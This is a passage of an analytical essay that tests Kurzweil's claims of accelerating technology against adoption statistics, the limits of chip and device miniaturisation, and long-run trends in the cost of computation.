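The choice of starting date matters more for broadcasting. Caslon Analytics' *Communication Statistics* says AM radio took 38 years to reach an American audience of 50 million, but only 15 years to reach 70 percent of households. By the mid-1930s, 70 percent of American households contained far more than 50 million people. The two figures can hardly both be right unless the 38 years begin a couple of decades earlier than the 15, presumably with the first wireless experiments in the 1890s, when households had no broadcasts to listen to.

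The chart likewise counts television's 26 years from when inventors were still demonstrating it. ITIF says that half of American homes had a television within eight years of its commercial launch. The web took seven years from its public release to reach a quarter of Americans. Much of the chart's gap between television and the web therefore comes from counting television from its demonstration stage and the web from its public release.

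How long smartphones took to spread also depends on which phone counts as the first. IBM sold the Simon, a touchscreen phone that could send email, in 1994, and Apple's first iPhone went on sale in June 2007. Half of US adults owned a smartphone by January 2013, more than eighteen years after the Simon's release and less than six years after the iPhone's.

Measuring how long a technology takes to climb from one level of adoption to another avoids having to choose a starting date. Radio rose from 10 percent of American households in 1925 to 68 percent a decade later, according to ITIF. Home broadband took slightly longer, rising from about 10 percent of adults in early 2002 to 68 percent in November 2012 in Pew's surveys. Smartphones took about four years to go from 35 to 68 percent, but Pew has no figures for their rise to 35 percent.

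The growth constant k in the logistic formula allows a comparison of these unequal stretches. With a ceiling of 100 percent, k is the change in log(p/(1 − p)) per year, where p is the adoption share. It is about 0.30 for radio, 0.28 for broadband and 0.33 for smartphones. By this measure, smartphones spread only about an eighth faster than radio had eighty years earlier. The comparison is rough because the radio figures cover households and Pew's cover adults, and because a lower ceiling would raise broadband's k.

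*Regarding the graph of technological adoption*, a 2008 blog post, ranked the five technologies that had taken the least time to reach 80 percent of American households. Radio was the fastest, followed by the microwave oven, the video recorder, colour television and the mobile phone. The mobile phone was the newest of the five but the slowest, so newer technologies have not always spread faster. However, radio was unusually fast for its time, so its lead doesn't show that nothing has sped up since.

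Another popular version of the claim compares how many years inventions took to reach 50 million users: 75 for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. This comparison is worse than Kurzweil's, because 50 million people were the entire population of the United States in 1880 but less than a fifth of it by the late 1990s. If the figures refer to the United States, the telephone could not have reached 50 million users in its first few years unless every American had one.

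### Existing networks, upgrades and missing technologies

The telephone spread slowly partly because companies had to build its network. World Economic Forum (2018) explains that this took an enormous amount of infrastructure, that connecting the last homes was especially difficult, and that a telephone was of little use until enough other people had one. Landlines did not reach four-fifths of American households until the 1960s. Early users of the web connected through those same telephone lines, often from computers they already owned. The chart therefore includes the decades spent building the network in the telephone's adoption time but not in the web's.

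Smartphone adoption also built on existing mobile phone use and networks. In May 2011, Pew found that 35 percent of adults had a smartphone and 83 percent had a mobile phone of some kind. By 2026 smartphone ownership had risen 56 points, but overall mobile phone ownership had risen only 15, so the other 41 points came from people replacing basic phones. These buyers were used to carrying a phone and paying a monthly bill for it, and phone masts already covered most places they went.

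The smartphone could reasonably count as a later model of the mobile phone, in which case its adoption began in the 1980s and took decades. It could also count as a new technology, because it put the internet and thousands of programs in people's pockets. I find the second view more natural for asking how phones changed daily life, but the first is better for measuring how fast people take up something new, because much of the hard work was done before smartphones appeared.

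Upgrades aren't always adopted quickly, though. High-definition television took about ten years to become mainstream, as colour television had four decades earlier, according to Writing for Your Life's *Technological acceleration*. Viewers already had sets, broadcasters and the habit of watching, but this didn't shorten the time it took.

Income also affects how quickly a technology spreads. ITIF points out that most Americans were poor when the telephone went on sale, so it would have spread slowly no matter how much people wanted it. Poor households today usually have some money to spare, and the price of a new device tends to fall within a few years. A richer population can adopt the same invention sooner even if inventors are no more productive than before.

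Some technologies are missing from the chart. ITIF lists home robots (introduced in 2002), wearable fitness trackers (2007), consumer 3D printers (2010) and virtual-reality goggles (2015), none of which was close to being in half of American homes when ITIF wrote. A commenter on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2012) argues more generally that today's slow technologies are still too rare for anyone to bother graphing. The commenter compares them with the electric or gas stove, whose curve was almost flat from 1900 to 1915 and which people now include in charts because it eventually succeeded.

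This omission alone can make adoption appear to speed up. Kurzweil published his chart in 2005, so a technology from 1875 could take up to 130 years to reach a quarter of Americans and still appear on it, but one from 1990 had to get there within fifteen years. Suppose that in every decade some inventions take ten years to spread and others take fifty. A chart made today would show both kinds for the early twentieth century but only the fast kind for recent decades, so the average adoption time would seem to fall although nothing had changed. To avoid this, researchers have to choose technologies at launch, including those that seem likely to fail, and follow all of them for the same number of years.

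### What studies of diffusion have found

In a 2000 study, the marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte examined the spread of 31 electrical products in American homes, using data from 1923 to 1996. He fitted a logistic curve to each product to estimate how fast it spread and the maximum share of homes it would reach. He started counting when 5 percent of homes had the product, so disputes about when it was invented matter less.

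He found that adoption had accelerated. A product that reached 5 percent of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum adoption, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980. Adoption speed therefore doubled in 34 years, growing by about 2 percent a year. But rising purchasing power, the business cycle, population changes and the kinds of product on sale accounted for almost all of the differences in speed. Once he allowed for these factors, he found no general trend towards faster adoption.

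The smartphone, which many people cite as proof of faster adoption, seems to have spread more slowly than Van den Bulte's earlier trend predicted. Extending that trend to a product that reached 5 percent of homes around 2008 gives about four years for the climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If the smartphone's ceiling is its present 91 percent, the climb ends at 82 percent. Adoption was still at 81 percent in February 2019, nearly eight years after Pew had found it at 35 percent. Van den Bulte measured households, and a new product can reach most households before most adults own one, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

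In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, with large differences between countries. Newer technologies arrived sooner. This broad sample supports the idea that diffusion has sped up. But the delays had been shrinking across the two centuries, long before computers, so the trend is not a sign that something special began with digital technology.

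Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. In their data on 25 technologies, poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in arrival times, but the gap in intensity of use had widened. A chart of first arrivals would therefore show the world adopting technology ever faster, even as many countries fell further behind in use. Smartphones could easily follow the same pattern. They are on sale almost everywhere, but the price rises of 2026 have hit hardest in the countries where fewer people can afford them.

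### Generative AI

Generative AI, which includes programs that write text and make images, is the best recent example of fast adoption. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 40 percent had used generative AI. The comparable figure was about 20 percent for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and for personal computers three years after the IBM PC came out. A year after that survey, the same researchers found that slightly more than half were using generative AI.

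The choice of starting date probably doesn't explain this. Counting could start with earlier language models, but few members of the public could have used those. The survey also asked about use at work and at home, so it didn't count people who had only heard of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's user base grew even faster. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The last doubling took eight months. But 800 million is about a tenth of the world's population, which leaves room for little more than three further doublings. At the same pace, those three would take about two years, so user growth must slow soon even if AI keeps improving.

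ChatGPT was also easier to distribute than any other technology discussed here. The basic version was free and worked on the internet-connected phones and computers that users already had, with nothing to install. Telephone companies spent decades running wires to people's homes, while OpenAI could offer its product to billions of people on the first day. The speed of adoption is evidence that many people found the chatbot worth trying, but not of how much they gained from it or how quickly the next version will arrive.

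Surveys can measure changes in adoption only if the wording of the question stays the same. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms about their use of AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and roughly a tenth said yes. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to more than a sixth. A chart that joined the two series would show AI use rising by well over half in a few weeks, although firms had hardly changed what they were doing.

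Faster diffusion still matters for forecasting. If billions of people can adopt a new program within months, a powerful invention could change work or politics before governments can respond, and inventors could earn money and learn from users sooner. In Kurzweil's mechanism, people use new tools to build better ones, so faster adoption could shorten that loop a little. But adoption is only one stage of the loop, and a country could spread every new device in a week without inventing more devices per decade. The adoption curves reflect cheaper distribution, richer buyers and networks built by earlier generations, none of which requires invention to have become faster.

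## Shrinking devices

The size of a device reflects invention more directly than the number of people who own it, which depends partly on incomes and existing networks. Computers that once filled rooms now fit in pockets, and some people expect them to keep shrinking to the size of blood cells. This forecast matters to Kurzweil's idea of a singularity because he expects tiny machines to travel through the capillaries into the brain and link it to much larger computers, so that people merge with AI.

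### The forecast and its arithmetic

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and he expected robots the size of blood cells by 2030. That rate reduces volume by a factor of 5.6³, or about 176, per decade. In 2006, he gave a rate of about five per dimension, which reduces volume by a factor of about 125. Kurzweil (2007) rounded this to "a factor of 100 per 3D volume per decade" for both electronic and mechanical devices, and concluded that they would become 100,000 times smaller in 25 years.

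He applied the figure to the smartphone in a WBUR interview, *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), and predicted computers as small as a blood cell in about 25 years, or around 2036. He made a similar forecast in a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), saying that computation that once filled a building would "soon fit in a blood cell". Later that year, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he spoke of robots the size of molecules entering the brain in the 2030s. Such robots would be far harder to build than a computer the size of a blood cell, since a red blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule.

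The factor of 100,000 follows from a rate of 100 per decade. Two decades give 100 × 100, and the remaining half-decade gives the square root of 100, which is 10. But a phone that shrinks by this factor is still much bigger than a red blood cell. The first iPhone had a volume of about 80 cubic centimetres, and a 100,000th of that is 0.8 cubic millimetres, about the size of a coarse grain of sand. A red blood cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres, roughly nine million times smaller.

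A whole phone may be an unfair starting point, because a machine in the bloodstream needs no screen or loudspeaker. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil said the computers then in the brains of some Parkinson's patients were the size of a pea. The processor chip alone is even smaller. The table assumes a pea of 0.2 cubic centimetres and a chip 100 square millimetres in area and 0.2 millimetres thick.

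| Starting object | Starting volume | Volume after 25 years | Red blood cells that would fit in it | Years to shrink to one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 80 cm³ | 0.8 mm³ | 9 million | 60 |
| Pea-sized implant | 0.2 cm³ | 0.002 mm³ | 22,000 | 47 |
| Processor chip | 0.02 cm³ | 0.0002 mm³ | 2,200 | 42 |

Even the bare chip would take 42 years to shrink to the size of a blood cell at Kurzweil's own rate. Counting from his 2011 interview, that would be in about 2053, seventeen years later than he said. For his forecast to work, the computer of 2011 would have had to be a cube about a fifth of a millimetre wide, the size of a fine grain of salt.

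### Why Moore's law is about density

The sum also assumes that computers lose 99 percent of their volume every decade. The usual evidence is Moore's law, but Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, was writing about the number of components on a chip and what they cost.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them but also makes a defect more likely. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to double every year, reaching about 65,000 by 1975.

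Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, such as wasting less of the surface on the gaps between components. Smaller features therefore explained only part of the growth. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

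Phone processors have also become denser without becoming smaller. Apple's A7 chip of 2013 had just over a billion transistors on about 100 square millimetres. Its A17 Pro of 2023 had 19 billion on almost the same area. By Kurzweil's rule, the chip should have lost 99 percent of its volume in those ten years. Apple instead used the smaller transistors to build a more capable chip.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

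Packing more transistors into the same area would have been of little use if the chip had overheated. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this. They proposed reducing the voltage along with the dimensions, an approach that engineers now call Dennard scaling. National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the calculation. The power that a square millimetre of chip consumes is proportional to

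N × C × F × V²

where N is the number of switching circuits in that area, C the electrical capacitance that each must charge, F the clock frequency and V the supply voltage. Suppose engineers divide every length and voltage by κ, typically 1.4. Then κ² times as many circuits fit in the area, the capacitance of each falls by κ, and the circuits can switch κ times faster. The power changes by a factor of

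κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Each new generation could therefore have twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, with no more heat per square millimetre.

The scheme depends on V falling. If V stays fixed while everything else changes as before, the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with each generation. Even if designers stop raising the clock frequency, it still rises by a factor of κ, or 40 percent.

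From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards, supply voltages fell slowly if at all, because transistors leak current. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold to keep the transistor fast. But the thermal energy of electrons depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the device, so some current always gets through when the switch is off. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and its figures imply a tenfold increase for every drop of about 80 millivolts.

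Chip makers had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, largely because designers roughly doubled clock frequencies each generation while transistors became only about 1.4 times faster. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising. By then, the insulating layer inside the transistor had also become thinner than about seven atoms, which let current leak through it, and manufacturers switched to materials such as hafnium oxide.

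Transistors kept shrinking after 2007, so Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended. But shrinking them no longer almost automatically made them faster at the same power. This is a problem for Kurzweil's argument, because he treats size and computing power as trends that improve together.

### What "2 nanometres" means

Manufacturers once named each generation of chips after a real length, but the names no longer match the lengths. According to the IEEE Spectrum article *The Node Is Nonsense*, Intel's 22-nanometre process of 2011 had transistor gates 26 nanometres long, upright strips of silicon 8 nanometres wide, and a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next, or about the width of one wire) of 40 nanometres. Advertisements for new phones therefore give the misleading impression that transistors are now almost as small as molecules. For example, Samsung makes the processor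 in its Galaxy S26+ with what it calls a 2-nanometre process.

All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* adds that the names aren't comparable between companies, so three manufacturers can each sell a "2-nanometre" process with different dimensions. A 2021 international industry roadmap projected that chips labelled "2.1-nanometre" would have wires 20 nanometres apart and gates 45 nanometres apart.

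The name of Intel's 18A process suggests 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres. But the closest wires in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use this process, are 36 nanometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. SemiAnalysis's laboratory found a tighter spacing of 32.5 nanometres in a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's third-generation 7-nanometre process. Yet SMIC's process has 38 percent lower transistor density than Intel's, so even a real length can be misleading on its own.

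The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide. Lifeboat Foundation's *Intel's 18A found to be faster but TSMC's N2 is denser* gives estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights for each company's densest type of circuit. They are 313 million for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 3-nanometre process. At TSMC's density, each transistor and its share of the surrounding space take up a square about 57 nanometres wide.

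Process names also make one of Kurzweil's forecasts look better than it was. In Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he expected the key features on a chip to measure about 4 nanometres by around 2020, after which they could shrink no further. TSMC was selling a process named "5-nanometre" in 2020, so he was nearly right if the name is taken as a measurement. But a forum post on SemiWiki reports that a teardown of that process found a minimum spacing of 28 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 14 nanometres. Kurzweil could fairly point to narrower features, such as the strips of silicon that were already 8 nanometres wide in 2011.

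These measurements allow a rough check of Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage. Line width fell from the 5 micrometres Moore reported in 1975 to 14 nanometres in 2020, a reduction of about 360-fold in 45 years, or 3.7-fold per decade. Kurzweil's 100-fold reduction in volume per decade requires 4.6-fold in each dimension. If all three dimensions had shrunk as fast as the lines did, volume would have fallen 50-fold per decade, or about 18,000-fold in 25 years. Even this overestimates the shrinkage, because a chip doesn't become thinner as fast as its lines become narrower. The shrinking also can't continue indefinitely. At 3.7-fold per decade, a line would be as narrow as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, about half a nanometre, by 2045.

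Still, a very simple processor could already be as small as a red blood cell, if it needed no power supply or means of communication. The cell is a disc about 8 micrometres across, and at TSMC's current density about 16,000 transistors would fit on a chip of that size. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300.

No manufacturer can build a phone processor small enough to fit in a blood cell. If the 19 billion transistors of an A17 Pro filled the cell's whole volume, each transistor and its wiring would have less than 5 cubic nanometres, enough for about 240 silicon atoms. Kurzweil expects the computer in the blood cell to be more powerful than today's phones.

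### The parts that resist shrinking

SRAM, the fast memory where processors keep the data they are working on, has shrunk more slowly than logic circuits. According to the same forum post, logic became 1.49 times denser between TSMC's 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, but SRAM only 1.29 times. In N3E, one version of the next process, the memory cell didn't shrink at all. The cells are considerably smaller in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which fits about 38 million bits per square millimetre, according to an article on SemiWiki, although some engineers had concluded after N3E that SRAM had reached its limit.

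Other parts are harder to shrink. Moore noted in 1965 that certain components, such as inductors, have to store energy in a volume and therefore can't become very small. He expected radio circuits to combine tiny chips with "relatively large tuning elements". Batteries have the same limit. A good lithium-ion battery stores about 700 watt-hours per litre, so one the size of a red blood cell would hold about 0.2 millionths of a joule, enough to run a one-watt phone for 0.2 millionths of a second.

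Antennas work best when they are roughly a quarter or half as long as the waves they send or receive. For the 2.4-gigahertz signals that Wi-Fi uses, half a wavelength is about 6 centimetres. Engineers can make shorter antennas, but they are less efficient. An antenna as wide as a red blood cell would work best in the infrared, which body tissue absorbs strongly.

Screens have stopped shrinking for a simpler reason: people have to read and touch them. Moore wrote in 1965 that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display to be feasible. Mobile phones did shrink at first. Motorola's first commercial handheld phone, from the early 1980s, weighed about 790 grams, and its 1996 StarTAC weighed 88 grams. Phones have become heavier since then. The volumes below are length times width times thickness from Apple's specifications, ignoring rounded edges and protruding cameras.

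| Phone | Year | Screen diagonal | Volume | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 2007 | 3.5 inches | 81 cm³ | 135 g |
| iPhone 5 | 2012 | 4.0 inches | 55 cm³ | 112 g |
| iPhone 17 | 2025 | 6.3 inches | 85 cm³ | 177 g |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 2025 | 6.9 inches | 112 cm³ | 233 g |

If the iPhone had followed Kurzweil's rule since 2007, the 2025 model would have been the size of a grain of rice. Apple could make a smaller phone than it does. It sold "mini" models in 2020 and 2021 and then dropped them, and its thin iPhone Air of 2025 takes up less space than the original iPhone despite a much larger screen. The growth of phones is therefore weak evidence that miniaturisation has reached a physical limit. But it undermines the argument that computers will keep shrinking because they have already gone from filling rooms to fitting in pockets, since that series of machines stopped shrinking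 at a size that suited human hands and eyes.

### The smallest working computers

Machines that nobody has to hold are a better test of how small computers can be. In 2018, IBM showed a computer about a millimetre square with several hundred thousand transistors, which it compared to a processor from 1990. The same year, engineers at the University of Michigan built one about 0.3 millimetres wide, with a volume of 0.04 cubic millimetres. It contained a simple processor and measured the temperature of small clusters of cells. Since then, researchers have put even smaller computers into microscopic robots.

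The Michigan engineers had to give up a lot to reach that size. Their earlier Micro Mote measured 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres and kept its program and data when external power was off. The smaller device had no battery and lost both when the light that powered it went out. It also used light to communicate, because a radio antenna would have been too big. David Blaauw, one of its designers, said it was a matter of opinion whether such a device could do enough to count as a computer.

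Kurzweil's calculation works much better if it starts from this machine instead of a phone. The machine's volume is about 440,000 times that of a red blood cell, so a 100-fold reduction per decade would shrink it to the size of one cell in 28 years, around 2046. That is only a decade later than the date he gave in 2011. However, the result would be a thermometer with a tiny processor. Kurzweil expects a device much more powerful than a smartphone, and no single machine has both a smartphone's power and the Michigan device's size.

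Powering even the thermometer would be a problem. The Michigan device ran on about 16 billionths of a watt, and at that rate a lithium-ion battery the size of a blood cell would last about 14 seconds. A machine deep in the brain would need to collect energy from its surroundings or receive it from outside.

### Stacking chips and changing materials

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips. By his estimate, one cubic inch of such nanotube circuits would have a million times the brain's computing power. In the 2009 interview, he said the change to three-dimensional molecular computing would come during the 2010s.

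Part of this has happened. Samsung began selling flash memory with 24 layers of cells in 2013, and manufacturers now make chips with more than 300. The processor in the Galaxy S26+ also has layers, on a much smaller scale. Current flows through stacks of thin silicon sheets within each transistor, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis*. But factories still make these chips by patterning silicon with light, and the self-organising molecular circuits Kurzweil described have not replaced them.

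Flash memory is the clearest example of how stacking lets chips store more even after their smallest features stop shrinking. Once manufacturers could add layers, they no longer needed to make each cell as narrow as possible, and early stacked chips had wider cells than the best flat ones. The number of bits on a chip still kept rising, and most buyers wanted that extra storage.

Heat makes stacking harder for processors than for memory. In 1965 Moore argued that chips wouldn't overheat because they were flat, which kept every source of heat close to a surface that could cool it. Ten layers of working processor would produce ten times as much heat over the same area, and the middle layers would have no cooling surface nearby. Memory produces less heat because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

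The reply does save part of Kurzweil's argument. If engineers can fit more circuits into each cubic millimetre, they can build a smaller machine with the same abilities or a more capable machine of the same size. For medical implants, they have a reason to choose the smaller machine. But they would still have to shrink its power supply and find a way for it to communicate, and denser circuits don't ensure that they can do either.

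Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that feature size was only one contributor to progress, and that price-performance was the best measure to track. Price-performance suits his broader argument about computing better, but it can improve for decades while computers stay the same size, so it doesn't show when a computer will fit in a blood cell.

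## Computing capacity and its cost

Computation has been getting cheaper for more than eighty years, and this is the best-supported trend in the argument for a singularity. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on it. But people who cite the trend often fail to distinguish between how much computation a dollar buys, how fast a single chip runs, and how much computation the world buys in total, which now grow at very different rates.

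### Forty-nine famous machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would have bought, in constant dollars. They start with the electromechanical tabulator of the 1890 US census and end with personal computers built on integrated circuits. The machines in between include a relay machine that British codebreakers used in the Second World War, a vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election victory, and computers made from separate transistors. The points curve upwards on the chart's logarithmic scale, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that the doubling time has shrunk from three years to one.

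The chart spans five kinds of hardware, so the trend doesn't depend on Moore's law, which covers only the last of them. However, Kurzweil chose famous computers, which is an odd way to select data. Most of them were fast for their day, so the chart shows roughly the best machine available at each date, which would be reasonable to plot if he had followed a stated rule. Some of the prices are also guesses, since nobody ever sold the codebreaking machine.

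Kurzweil also changes his unit of computation. For 2000 and later, he counts the simple calculations that imitate connections between brain cells, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary instructions. He disclosed this change and estimated that it brought his dates forward by about six years. That estimate holds only if computing power per dollar doubles every year or so. If it doubles every 2.6 years, a factor of 100 brings the dates forward by seventeen years.

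### Nordhaus's reconstruction

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) built a much larger series from 253 devices. His unit is the speed of a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how long they took to add, later ones by formulas that included memory and the length of the numbers they handled, and modern ones by standard test programs. He joined these measures into one index. He also combined the yearly cost of owning each machine with an estimate of its running cost.

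The index combines several measures, so errors could have built up over its trillionfold range. To check it, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with the index's estimate of 410 billion.

Nordhaus found that the speed of computation rose about 2 trillion-fold from 1850 to 2006. The amount of computation a dollar could buy rose 7 trillion-fold, and the amount an hour's wages could buy rose 73 trillion-fold. Nearly all of this growth came after 1944, which he estimated with a statistical test to be the most likely start of rapid growth. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

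Nordhaus's series differs most from the others between 1900 and 1940. *Figure from ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), a chart from the roboticist's book, put the gain in speed over those years at a thousandfold. The formula Kurzweil printed for his curve implies a gain of about 6,000-fold per dollar over the same period. The data for these years are poor. Nordhaus found only 12 machines from before 1940 with prices and speeds he considered reasonably reliable, and he reports that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The 1890 census tabulator could count about one punched card every two seconds but couldn't subtract or multiply, so any figure for its instructions per second is partly invented. But an error of a factor of three is too small to explain the difference between the tenfold gain in Nordhaus's series and Kurzweil's 6,000-fold gain. Much of that difference may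 depend on whether the first relay computers, which appeared around 1940, count as the end of the old trend or the start of the new one.

The table compares how long computation per dollar took to double. The Nordhaus figures come from his estimated rates for each period. The Kurzweil figures come from the formula for his curve, evaluated near the middle of each period.

| Period | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's curve |
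|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear growth | 3.2 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil's doubling time shrinks smoothly because he fitted a smooth curve. In Nordhaus's series, the doubling time lengthens for thirty years, drops sharply in the mid-1980s and then lengthens slightly. Progress was faster on average after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, which gives Kurzweil some support. But the series is flat at first, then rises suddenly and has one later burst, which is poor evidence for a law of steadily accelerating growth.

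Because the start was sudden, someone in 1939 who extended the prewar trend would have missed the computer age completely. Breaks do happen in technology, but this one could not have been predicted from the earlier trend.

Nordhaus warns against treating the trillions-fold improvement in computing he estimated as a measure of human benefit, because people use computation for less valuable tasks as it gets cheaper. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so even very fast progress in them had little effect on the whole economy for decades.

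### Tuomi's objections

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that there was no point in asking when Moore's law would end because "it never was valid". In 2003 he criticized Kurzweil's use of such trends, and Kurzweil replied the same year. They disagreed about definitions, the choice of machines and price adjustments.

Tuomi is right that the definition of Moore's law has shifted. In 1965 Moore wrote about the number of components on chips with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was counting components on the most complex chips. In the 1980s people began to speak of transistors doubling every 18 months, and in the 1990s they spoke of processor power doubling, then of computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi also found a flaw in the 1975 calculation in which Moore credited a hundredfold gain to cleverness. Moore plotted a 16,384-bit chip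 at about 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. The changes in definition matter for forecasts because, over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives a gain of about 10,000-fold, while doubling every two years gives only about 1,000-fold.

This weakens the common argument that Moore's law proves computers get cheaper, but it does not affect Kurzweil's chart, which tracks price-performance.

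Tuomi also thought the law owed its popularity to "selective choice of supporting data", and Kurzweil's 49 machines are open to the same complaint. In his 2005 book Kurzweil also compared the IBM computer he had used as a student in 1967 with a notebook computer of 2004. The notebook gave about 22 million times as much processing speed per dollar, a doubling every 18 months. He picked these two machines as well, but the gain is so large that even a tenfold overstatement would lengthen the doubling time only to 21 months. Other estimates agree fairly well. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain in instructions per dollar every 5.6 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil is therefore right about the scale of progress since the war, though the choice of machines could easily affect the bend in his curve.

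The dispute over prices is about what counts as a better computer. Official statisticians try to estimate how the price of a computer of constant quality has changed by putting a value on memory, disk drives and other features. After reviewing such estimates, Tuomi concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular versions of Moore's law, including the claim that computing power at fixed cost doubles every 18 months. The official US index for personal computers implies that a dollar bought twice as much computer every 2.4 years from 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus measured speed directly and found that the computing speed a dollar bought doubled every 1.2 years from 1990 to 2002.

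Kurzweil's chart adjusts only for general inflation, so doubts about the value of features don't affect it. Nordhaus thinks the official index falls more slowly partly because it used component prices rather than performance tests. Buyers also pay for things other than calculation. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a $218 processor, and the rest paid for disk drives, ports, software and the box. Kurzweil chose the right measure for asking when a computer could match the brain's raw speed, but the official index is closer to what most buyers got for their money.

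### What a dollar buys now

The computation a dollar buys appears to have grown more slowly in recent years than either Kurzweil or Nordhaus found for the 1990s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that for AI chips it has risen by about 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an internet forum post, argues that such estimates are too pessimistic because they cover a single kind of hardware nearing the top of its S-curve. If a successor arrives and Kurzweil's longer trend continues, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times as much computation by 2030, by the post's estimate, compared with about ten times under ordinary exponential growth. One commenter, a former chip designer, replied with a list of record-low prices for computation. The first hundredfold gain on the list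 took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the next took nine, and the latest took eleven. By that count, the doubling time has lengthened from about eleven months to twenty.

Three years later, the commenter's view looks better. Kurzweil's curve requires calculations per dollar to rise about tenfold between 2023 and 2026. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card of 2022 cost $1,600 and could do 661 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, or 413 trillion per $1,000. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, cost $2,000 and could do about 838 trillion, or 419 trillion per $1,000. Flagship cards are rarely the best value, and Nvidia's data-centre chips improved more over the same period, but nothing on sale comes near a tenfold gain.

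The figures also depend on what counts as a calculation. The RTX 4090 does about 82 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose circuits, and 661 trillion with 8-bit numbers in circuits built for AI. The advertised figure rises to 1,321 trillion if half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern that lets the card skip them. A chart that switched from the first figure to the last would show a sixteenfold gain on the same card. Part of the recent progress in AI chips comes from switching to shorter numbers and specialised circuits in this way. The gain is real, because AI programs run well with short numbers, but designers can't keep halving numbers that are already down to 4 bits.

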